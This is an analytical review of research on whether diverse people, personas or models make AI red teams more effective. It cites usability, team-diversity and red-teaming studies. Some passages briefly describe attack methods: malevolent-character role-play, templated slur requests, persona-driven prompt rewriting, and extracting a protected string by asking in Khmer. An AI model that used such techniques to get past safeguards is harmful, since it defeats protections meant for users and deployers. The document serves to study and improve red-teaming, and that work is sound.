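Two specialists who review the same product rarely list the same faults. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003), in *The evaluator effect*, reviewed eleven studies of three common methods for finding usability problems. They measured any-two agreement, the number of problems that both evaluators report divided by the number that either reports. If two people list ten problems each and four are the same, their agreement is 4 out of 16, or 25%. Average agreement between people who had evaluated the same system with the same method ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, and they did so about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

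Some experiments show every evaluator the same recordings, so low agreement can't be explained by evaluators trying different things and seeing different failures. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. They reported 93 problems in total. All four evaluators reported 20% of these, and 46% were each reported by only one evaluator.

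In a similar study, *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had 19 experienced professionals look for problems in recordings of five users. Nine watched sessions with a moderator present, and each reported on average 33% of the problems reported by the whole group of nine. The other ten watched sessions without a moderator, and each reported on average 32% of their group's total. For problems that at least one person considered serious or critical, the averages rose to 50% with a moderator and 40% without.

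They also disagreed about severity. Among the problems that several people reported, one person rated the problem "critical" and another rated it "minor" in 24% of cases with a moderator and 30% without. Everyone had seen the same user struggle with the same screen, so they differed only in recognition. Red team members who read the same transcripts would probably disagree in a similar way, even if they had the same training.

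This makes the value of a mixed team harder to prove. Suppose a team of engineers brings in a lawyer, who reports thirty failures that nobody else had noticed. Her legal training may explain only a little of that gain, because another engineer might have added twenty-five. A fair test would compare the lawyer with one more engineer who has the same hours and access. Some of the disagreement is presumably luck as well, and a single evaluator who watched the tapes again a month later might produce a rather different list.

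It is also hard to count the failures a team finds. If one tester writes that a summary left out an allergy and another writes that the model drops items from the end of long records, somebody has to decide whether they have reported one failure or two. According to MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, only one of the reviewed studies defined how it matched problem reports. In the others, the judges, usually the researchers themselves, did not describe their method. If people from different professions describe the same failure in different words, a careless count will make a mixed team look more productive than it is.

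### Diversity and performance in ordinary teams

Far more research exists on whether diverse teams perform better at work in general. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. Their study is a registered report, so they fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had the results. They also decided beforehand that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, since it would explain less than 1% of the differences in performance.

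Every average fell below that threshold. The table compares their results with those of an earlier meta-analysis by van Dijk and colleagues (2012), as Wallrich and colleagues summarise it.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation, Wallrich and colleagues | Range expected to hold 80% of true correlations | Average correlation, van Dijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 | −0.02 |
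| Cognitive ("deep-level" in the 2012 work) | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Job-related | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 | 0.05 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.042 means that, of two teams picked at random, the one with more job-related diversity performs better about 51% of the time. The wide ranges are more interesting than the averages, because diversity goes with clearly better performance in some settings and clearly worse performance in others. Wallrich and colleagues could explain only a little of this variation.

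Disciplinary diversity falls under two of their categories. They class degree subject as cognitive diversity, along with personality, values and level of education, and a member's function in the organisation as job-related diversity. Diversity in degree subject, function, nationality, gender and length of service each had a small, statistically significant positive correlation with performance, but diversity in age, ethnicity, level of education and values did not.

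A few of the results are relevant to red-teaming. Research and development teams had an average correlation of 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams. The gap between outcomes involving creativity or innovation and other outcomes was nearly the same. The link was stronger on more complex tasks for job-related and cognitive diversity, but not for demographic diversity. These results fit the idea that different knowledge helps when people must come up with possibilities, but none of the average correlations reached 0.1.

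The advantage of job-related over demographic diversity is also less certain than the table suggests. When Wallrich and colleagues excluded ratings by managers or team members and used only objective measures of performance, both correlations were about 0.025. Raters may expect teams with varied jobs to do well. Publication bias, however, could make the gap look too small, because significant negative results for demographic diversity were published only about a third as often as the researchers' model predicted. The true correlation for demographic diversity may therefore be lower than 0.014.

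The 0.042 figure is a poor estimate of what a pharmacist adds to a red team. About 43% of the data concerned top management teams, and the outcomes included company profits, which depend on much besides who sits on the board. A red team's makeup affects its coverage of a system's failures much more directly. The teams in these studies also had to work together, so the figures include any friction that diversity caused. Testers who attack a model separately and pool their logs avoid most of that friction. The meta-analysis does rule out the general claim that diverse teams can be relied on to perform much better, which is roughly the assumption behind NIST's advice.

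### How discussion loses what members know

One explanation for such small averages is that teams fail to use the knowledge they have. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes how this can happen, using an example whose numbers fit the penicillin case. Suppose an engineer, a nurse and a hospital manager investigate that case together, and seven pieces of evidence point to the shortened checking time as the main cause while four point to the software that cut the oldest pages.

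All three investigators know the four pieces of evidence that point to the software. They also all know one of the seven pieces that point to the checking time, and each knows two more that the others don't. Each investigator therefore has four reasons to blame the software and three to blame the checking time, although the full evidence favours the checking time by seven to four. This arrangement is called a hidden profile. The group can see where the evidence points only if its members exchange what they separately know.

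Discussion tends not to bring this out, partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people mostly recall and mention what supports the view they already hold, which in this example is the wrong one for all three.

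In their experiment, 228 students, in groups of four, chose a student president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every member read the complete profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In another condition, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of the bad ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. Between them, the members of each group still had the complete profiles. These groups tended to choose whoever had the most support before discussion, and memory tests indicated that discussion had reinforced the members' distorted picture of the candidates.

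The effect has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups facing one were about eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members had all the information. Paying groups for the right choice apparently doesn't solve the problem, since they still failed when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes did so in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*.

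Sharing all the information is not enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested individuals instead of groups. Each participant first received partial information about job candidates, then read the record of a discussion in which the speakers had shared every fact. Participants still hardly ever found the best candidate. They had formed a preference from the first facts, and it influenced how they judged the rest. An investigator who has spent a week on the software explanation may judge the nurse's statement in the same way.

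These experiments deliberately arrange the facts to mislead, so they exaggerate how often a real team will go wrong. If the engineer's evidence, the nurse's and the manager's all support the same conclusion, discussing only what they share does no harm. A group's expectations also matter. In the experiment behind *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups of students discussed a murder mystery. Those who believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit found the right suspect more often than those who believed they didn't. Incident investigators can seldom count on a definite answer, because most incidents have several contributing factors and no agreed way to rank them.

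This applies more to some stages of an AI red team's work than to others. A reproducible jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) stays in the log whether or not anyone mentions it in a meeting, so the search itself should lose little. The danger comes when the team meets to decide which findings are serious and which to report. A pharmacist may be the only person there who knows why a particular answer is dangerous, while three engineers may spend the meeting discussing the jailbreak they all found.

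Investigators face this danger throughout. A sensible precaution is for each of them to write down the evidence and the possible factors before the first discussion, so that a fact only one person knows is recorded even if that person doesn't speak up. Given Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's result, it would also help if someone who has not yet formed a view read the complete file.

### Assigned viewpoints

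If a team needs a different perspective, it might be cheaper to assign one to an existing employee than to hire someone new. Software engineers have tried this with a method called perspective-based reading. One inspector reads a requirements document as a future user of the software, another as the designer and a third as the tester. Each also has a task to do while reading. The tester, for instance, tries to write test cases and notes every place where the document doesn't say what the program should do.

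Early experiments favoured perspective-based reading, but Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments and found no clear benefit. On requirements documents, teams with assigned perspectives did better than teams that read without any method but worse than teams with an ordinary checklist, so at least part of the gain over unguided reading probably comes from having any method at all. The technique may be even less effective than these results suggest, because he also found strong signs of researcher bias.

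Assigned disagreement has a similar record. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which one member was told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated the others' thinking better than any of the several versions of devil's advocate they tried. This is a problem for the "tenth man" approach, because people who know that a colleague is acting a part can easily discount the argument, and the actor has no reason to keep looking for a better one.

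Assigning roles can still help groups share information. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with a procedure in which members advocated for the options. The advocacy groups discussed more of the information that everybody had and more of what only one member had. If investigators keep returning to one explanation, assigning someone to argue for another could at least get neglected evidence mentioned.

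None of these studies compares an engineer told to think like a pharmacist with an actual pharmacist, the comparison a red-team manager needs. The instruction can direct the engineer's attention to things she knows but would otherwise ignore, such as how a tired patient might misread an answer, but it can't give her knowledge she lacks. If she doesn't know that people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, she will pass a summary that says "daily", an error that can kill. The same doubt applies to a language model told to play a persona, although the model may well know about methotrexate.

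The success of checklists suggests a compromise. A pharmacist could spend a day writing down the twenty dosing errors that worry her most, and the engineers could then search for them without giving up a place on the team to her. The list would miss failures she would have recognised only on seeing them, and a new AI system may produce many of these.

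## Controlled comparisons of who tests an AI system

A fair test of diversity in a red team would have people with different backgrounds attack the same model under the same instructions, and have other people judge the results. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran an experiment close to this in January 2024. They compared people by race and gender, not by profession, so their experiment is better evidence about lived experience than about what a doctor or a lawyer would add.

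### Attackers and judges in the STAR study

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, each time trying to make it break a particular rule. Software used a template to write instructions for each attempt, specifying the rule, the kind of use to imitate and how hard to push. For rules about hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the software also picked a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group (the "in-group") made half of these attacks, and non-members (the "out-group") made the other half.

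Two annotators then read each conversation and rated, on a four-point scale, whether the chatbot had broken the rule. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. Annotators normally belonged to the group under attack, but the researchers deliberately gave some of the conversations to non-members too. The study measures any effect of membership on the attack separately from any effect on the judgment.

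| | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Conversations judged to be hate speech | 50% | 40% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations judged to contain stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.33 |
| Both rules together, as judged | 45% | 38% | 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if membership made no difference. At the usual 0.05 threshold, in-group attackers did not do significantly better than out-group attackers, and on the rule they were told to target they did slightly worse. Calculating back from the p-values gives a plausible range for the true in-group advantage of −9 to +3 percentage points on the targeted rule and −1 to +13 on any rule. A large advantage at breaking the targeted rule is therefore unlikely, but a moderate advantage at breaking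 any rule is still possible.

It is also unclear whether the testers or the annotators judged these successes. Before the annotators saw a conversation, the testers recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other rule. If the 41% comes from those records, some of it may reflect which violations in-group testers noticed rather than which they provoked.

The judging result is firmer, at least for hate speech, but the combined figures are less reliable. The paper gives the combined out-group rate as 30% in one sentence and as 38% and 39% in its tables. Even the table figures are lower than the out-group rate for either rule alone, which could not result from simply pooling the data. A combined gap of four or five points is more plausible than seven.

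The distinction between elicitation and recognition matters for staffing. Suppose a red team has logged 1,000 conversations about hate speech. At the rates in the table, out-group readers would flag 400 of them and in-group readers 500, a gain of 100 without anyone making another attack. Reading is also quicker. The hours that Weidinger and colleagues report work out to nearly 12 minutes per attack and less than 6 per rating. If the team has only a few hours from people in the affected group, it should probably use them for reading logs. NIST similarly suggests that when experts are scarce, members of the public write prompts and specialists check them. Here the scarce expertise is lived experience.

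A higher flag rate isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no definitive standard for what counts as hate speech. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the affected group's judgment should carry more weight anyway, which is a claim about legitimacy as much as accuracy. The annotators' written reasons suggest that the two groups look for different things. In-group readers more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Out-group readers seemed more likely to object when the chatbot left a user's offensive remark unchallenged, and more likely to excuse an answer because it had a disclaimer. A panel with both groups would presumably flag some cases that either group alone would let through.

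Medical professionals and fact-checkers also judged the conversations in their own fields. But Weidinger and colleagues report no comparison with laypeople reading the same conversations, so the study can't show how many medical errors doctors catch that laypeople would miss.

### Do members of a group always see more harm?

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 short posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three members and three non-members of the relevant group rated each post. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and overall non-members saw more harm, the reverse of the result in STAR. Non-members tended to see harm that members did not in posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and Black people, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asians.

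Differences in the material may explain some of the conflict. STAR's annotators read conversations that averaged 16 turns, while many of these posts stood alone. When Suvarna and colleagues surrounded posts with an invented conversation, non-members on average missed more of the harm that members saw, which is closer to the STAR result. Even then, non-members more often made the opposite error of seeing harm that members did not. A red team should therefore expect members of a group to judge harm differently from non-members, but not necessarily more strictly.

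Membership can't account for the whole 27.5% either. Agreement among the raters of each group's posts was only moderate, between 0.30 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two panels of three Muslims would also disagree about some posts, just as two usability specialists list different faults, so one Muslim on a red team can't speak for all Muslims. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) similarly criticizes comparisons of in-groups with out-groups for obscuring differences within a community, and its authors expected low agreement about slurs even among members.

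When judgments can be checked against a correct answer, members of the relevant group seem to have a small advantage. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared annotators' judgments with the emotions that writers reported for their own posts. Annotators from the writer's demographic group recognised those emotions somewhat better than other annotators did. Recognising a stranger's emotions is very different from judging a chatbot, but this comparison measures accuracy and not just strictness.

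*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied images instead of text. In it, 637 people, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, rated the harm in 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. Differences between groups were small on average. When raters judged harm to themselves, a randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of rating an image as more harmful than a randomly chosen man would, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. The gaps were smaller when raters judged harm to others.

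Even when groups differ little on average, one group can notice problems in a few items that the others miss. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 bias images, panels of Black, Latino and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the other panel usually passed. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men passed. The researchers had chosen images on which earlier raters disagreed, so these shares would probably be lower in an ordinary test. Even so, 6% might be enough to justify including these raters if a team is trying to find every serious failure.

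The same study offers a rough comparison with specialists. Five raters trained in a safety policy had already judged each image. They missed many bias cases that the varied raters most often scored as harmful, but did better on sexual and violent images. The comparison favors the varied panel because its own judgments were the standard. The varied panel also had at least 20 raters per image, compared with five specialists, and nobody had recorded the specialists' demographics. Training, number of raters and background could each explain the gap.

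### Engineers whose errors coincide

NIST's playbook lists a field experiment on AI engineers, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), among its references for diverse teams. The researchers asked about 400 engineers each to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application. Most of the engineers were students on a university machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

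Some engineers received data that left out certain kinds of people, as real hiring data often does, and others received data without that flaw. The data was the main source of biased predictions. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. Engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias did no better. These results count against the idea, found in another of NIST's references, that a firm gets less biased AI by hiring more diverse programmers.

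However, the engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, and particularly by gender. Two men tended to be wrong about the same people. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman worked better than averaging those of two men, although the women's predictions were no more accurate than the men's. If two predictors have the same error variance V, and their errors have correlation r, then:

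error variance of their average = V × (1 + r) / 2

To use made-up correlations, averaging two predictions leaves 90% of the variance if they correlate at r = 0.8 and 70% if they correlate at r = 0.4. It leaves half if they are uncorrelated, which is roughly how Cowgill and colleagues describe predictions from engineers of different genders. Their four-page summary doesn't give the measured correlations, so the actual gain from averaging could be large or trivial.

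Littlewood's model of fault-finding predicts this pattern for two equally good kinds of searcher. The result is also a rare case in which a demographic trait correlated with different errors among people doing identical technical work. However, the engineers were building a model rather than attacking one, and 71% of them were men and only about 5% were Black or Latino. STAR didn't test whether male and female red-teamers also miss different failures, and that question remains open.

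### Language models that miss the same things

A red team that uses language models from different companies as inexpensive testers and judges may gain less diversity than it hopes, because the models' errors are highly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may therefore be less useful as second opinions on each other than older ones were.

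Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a headcount. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about this many independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

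Results from forecasting are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. The comparison is loose because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions.

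Correlated errors are a bigger problem for judging than for searching. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A red team that uses models as attackers can hope for something like the higher figure, because one success is enough and somebody can check it by running the attack again. A team that lets the same models vote on which answers are harmful gets the lower one. (With 15 models and a short list of options, some of those correct answers were surely lucky guesses.)

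Choosing models from different families sounds like the obvious remedy, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it. They looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the two accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, then:

chance that both accept it = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

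This is the earlier covariance formula with the covariance written as a correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one method of reading the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

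An invented example shows how that can happen. Two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, so both accept 9.8% of them. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 8.2%. If the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the shared error rate is 9.5%, and nearly all of the benefit is lost. The same arithmetic applies when a manager replaces a specialist with a slightly weaker outsider.

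Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models two opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For written answers, this caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. It can't catch cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which are more worrying.

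### Personas in automated red-teaming

If models from different companies think alike, giving one model a persona might still make it think differently. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried this by adding personas to RainbowPlus, an existing method in which a language model rewrites starting prompts to make them more effective. Some personas were red-teaming experts, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. Attack success against a single target model rose from 11% without a persona to 28% with the best expert persona and 13% with each of the two hand-written ordinary users.

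*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six target models and added new personas that a model invented to suit each prompt. The table gives averages over the six models. The variety score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Attack success | Variety of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Best hand-written expert | 25.7% | 0.580 |
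| Other hand-written expert | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas clearly raised attack success. Ordinary-user personas barely changed it, and the small gains from the two hand-written ones in 2025 became small losses across six models. The invented ordinary users added variety, so a team that cares about coverage might want both expert and ordinary-user personas. However, the variety score counts words rather than failures, and a hundred differently worded prompts may all expose the same flaw. The same language model also wrote the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, so any kind of harm it can't recognise would be missing from every row.

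The political strategist and yoga instructor were personas, not real participants, so the table isn't evidence that real experts break models or that real laypeople broaden the search. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they hadn't designed the method to reproduce what people with those backgrounds would do, and that the personas could be stereotyped. In 2026 they asked 11 industry practitioners to try an interactive version, and one said that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than like a member of it.

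Ratings of images give a more direct test of whether a persona can stand in for a person. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small language model to rate images as, say, an Asian woman over 44 would, and compared its scores with those of real people in that group. The average rank correlation was about 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Without any demographic details it was 0.02, so the persona helped, but the match was still poor. A larger model might do better, but based on these results, replacing a person with a persona would lose most of what that person would have noticed.

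Personas may be more useful for giving people ideas than for replacing them. All 11 practitioners said the tool suggested directions they wouldn't have thought of, even though they had written the personas themselves. Those who edited the resulting prompts more had more successful attacks, while those who wrote more personas had fewer. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only 11 people and they all tried the manual method first and the personas last.

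### The same attacker with different instructions

A persona is a paragraph of extra instructions, so other changes to the instructions might have worked as well. Feffer, who led the 2024 review of red-team exercises, studied this with Qian and other colleagues in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They examined 228 works on red-teaming, 190 of them automated, and found that instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, how narrowly they defined the risk and whether they gave examples. Two tests of the same system for the same harm could give testers almost entirely different instructions.

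They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, with one language model as the attacker throughout. They took instructions from five real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail. They used each of the resulting 45 sets of instructions for 100 attacks on each of five target models. After they discarded faulty responses, 20,812 attacks remained.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success |
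|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or narrow description of the risk | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of the harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The gap between instructions with and without examples is about seven points, larger than the gap between in-group and out-group attackers in STAR. Feffer and colleagues also estimated that the odds of success typically shift by a factor of 1.31 with the target model and 1.24 with the kind of harm named in the instructions. Shifts of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 21% and 20%, respectively. What a team is told to look for may therefore matter nearly as much as which model it tests. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a stronger attacker.

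Some of these results are less reliable than a sample of 20,812 attacks would suggest. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, but whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises they came from, so other differences between the exercises could explain the effects of examples and definitions. All the factors together, including the choice of target, explained only about a tenth of the variation in success. No people took part. Language models are known to be sensitive to wording, and a human tester might be unaffected by a change that alters a model's behavior.

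People respond somewhat to instructions. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, reminding engineers that algorithms can be biased made their predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Adding a short technical guide to the reminder reduced bias for the engineers who understood and followed it. Most engineers given the guide didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers given only the reminder.

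This makes instructions a serious alternative explanation whenever somebody compares two separate exercises and credits the difference to who took part. STAR's conversations centred on different themes from those in two earlier exercises, largely because the instructions asked for them. Instructions are a less likely explanation for differences between in-group and out-group attackers within STAR, since the same software wrote the instructions for both. But Weidinger and colleagues told in-group annotators that their lived experience made them best placed to judge harm to their group. If out-group annotators didn't see the same message, some of the gap in hate speech ratings may come from the message rather than the experience.

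Instructions are also far cheaper to change than a team, so a red-team lead who is disappointed with the results could try new instructions before hiring anybody. To find out what a doctor adds, the lead would have to give the doctor and the engineers the same instructions, or write several versions and assign them to the testers at random.

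## Records of public and community red-team exercises

Public red-team exercises have involved far more people, and a wider range of people, than the experiments. Their records usually show who took part and what they found, but rarely what a different team would have found with the same models, instructions and time, so it is hard to tell how much the mix of people affected the results.

### A crowd of 324, and the fifty who did most of the work

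Anthropic ran the best-documented early exercise, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The company hired 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It asked them to get a chatbot to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" on almost any subject. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated how well the attack had gone. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them as successes.

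About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, some 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 for each of the others. The data therefore mostly reflects how those 50 people think, however varied the full group was. Some workers also saved effort by reusing a template, repeatedly asking for an insulting term, beginning with a given letter, for one group or another. Mechanical Turk workers had a financial incentive to repeat themselves because they earned a fixed sum per five conversations.

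Only 115 of the workers answered a demographic survey. About two-thirds of them had a college degree, twice the national share, and just one was Hispanic. Some workers were much better at the job than others, but because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't match the answers to the attacks and check whether education or age was related to the difference.

The study contains one informal comparison with a different team. A few Anthropic staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful attack, which was missing from the data produced by the crowd of 324 outsiders. No one in the crowd asked for harmful computer code either, although the models had learned some programming. The crowd's attacks also included surprises, such as a cluster about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways, so neither group found everything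 the other did.

### Thousands of visitors at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked eight companies' models over two and a half days. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports 2,244 participants. They held 17,469 conversations, or about eight each, according to the slides in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

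The organisers tried to attract people who don't usually attend. SeedAI, a nonprofit co-organiser, flew in students from 18 states, and Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* mentions 220 from community colleges. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, told KQED that people with different backgrounds have different linguistic styles and somewhat different ways of thinking critically. This is plausible, and it could be tested, because the students faced the same 21 challenges in the same room as the hackers. Comparing the two groups' findings would reveal much more about diversity than the total number of conversations does.

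In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the White House expected the data to show how participants approached the challenges and how well the companies' safeguards worked. Both are useful to know, but they can be learned without asking who the participants were.

### A national qualifier and a team of top scorers

NIST's pilot of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled for the online exercise in autumn 2024. The organisers particularly invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers.

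The organisers then chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers and brought it to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The team split into two groups and attacked office software from four developers, looking for six categories of risk. Kennedy and colleagues write that the selection still produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. If so, an organiser with a large open pool may be able to get both variety and skill.

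This was close to the hiring question that Hong and Page claimed to answer. If one of the two groups had been drawn at random from the other 427 people, the exercise would have shown how much selecting by score helped. Scores in the qualifier could still be compared with results at the conference to see whether skill at breaking a meal planner carries over to office software. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of both events but give no figures for what participants found. Their case for public red-teaming, which they make partly as organisers of these events, therefore rests more on argument than on results.

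### Nine countries in Singapore

Much better numbers are available for the challenge that IMDA, a Singapore government agency, held in late 2024 with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, who met in person to test four models for cultural stereotypes. That description may be a little loose, since Japan's six participants came from two universities, a national research centre for language models, the country's AI safety institute and its deep learning association (University of Tokyo, 2024). Another 308 people took part in the challenge online.

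Before the event, the experts met in workshops to list the biases that mattered in their countries. IMDA started the discussion from a benchmark built around biases in the United States. Indian participants added caste, which the benchmark leaves out. An American team could have learned about caste quickly, but it would have had to know to look for it. Vietnamese participants pointed to prejudice against the young, where a Western tester would probably expect prejudice against the old. Of the 1,335 findings that annotators accepted at the in-person event, 127 (9.5%) were in a category for biases specific to one country.

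Recognizing some of the findings also took local knowledge. One tester asked for a dialogue among three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name (Kok Wei), the drinker an Indian name (Siva) and the drug user a Malay name (Razif). These are familiar racial stereotypes in Singapore, but most people elsewhere would read the dialogue as harmless fiction.

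Testers flagged answers they considered biased, and trained annotators then accepted or rejected them.

| Part of the challenge | Answers flagged | Accepted by annotators | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards may hold up less well outside English, but warns that other factors could affect the comparison. The comparison is uncertain partly because the percentages measure how often an annotator agreed with a tester, not how often a model failed. Staff connected with IMDA judged the English conversations from all nine countries, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. A Singaporean who reads an English joke about people from Chungcheong may reject a tester's judgement that a Korean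 would accept, which could explain part of the gap between 49% and 67%.

Annotators accepted 60% of the experts' flags across both languages, almost the same share as for the online participants. This suggests that the experts were no better at judging what counts as bias, but the evidence is weak because the online participants worked in their own time over twelve days, in a slightly different set of languages, and may have included experts.

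The second challenge, in 2026, covered leaks of protected data. IMDA recruited more than 80 experts, this time including people from cybersecurity and AI research. Participants succeeded by extracting a hidden string of text, so success no longer depended on an annotator's opinion. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed over an hour and 58 techniques to extract the string from an app in English. In Khmer, the same app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words.

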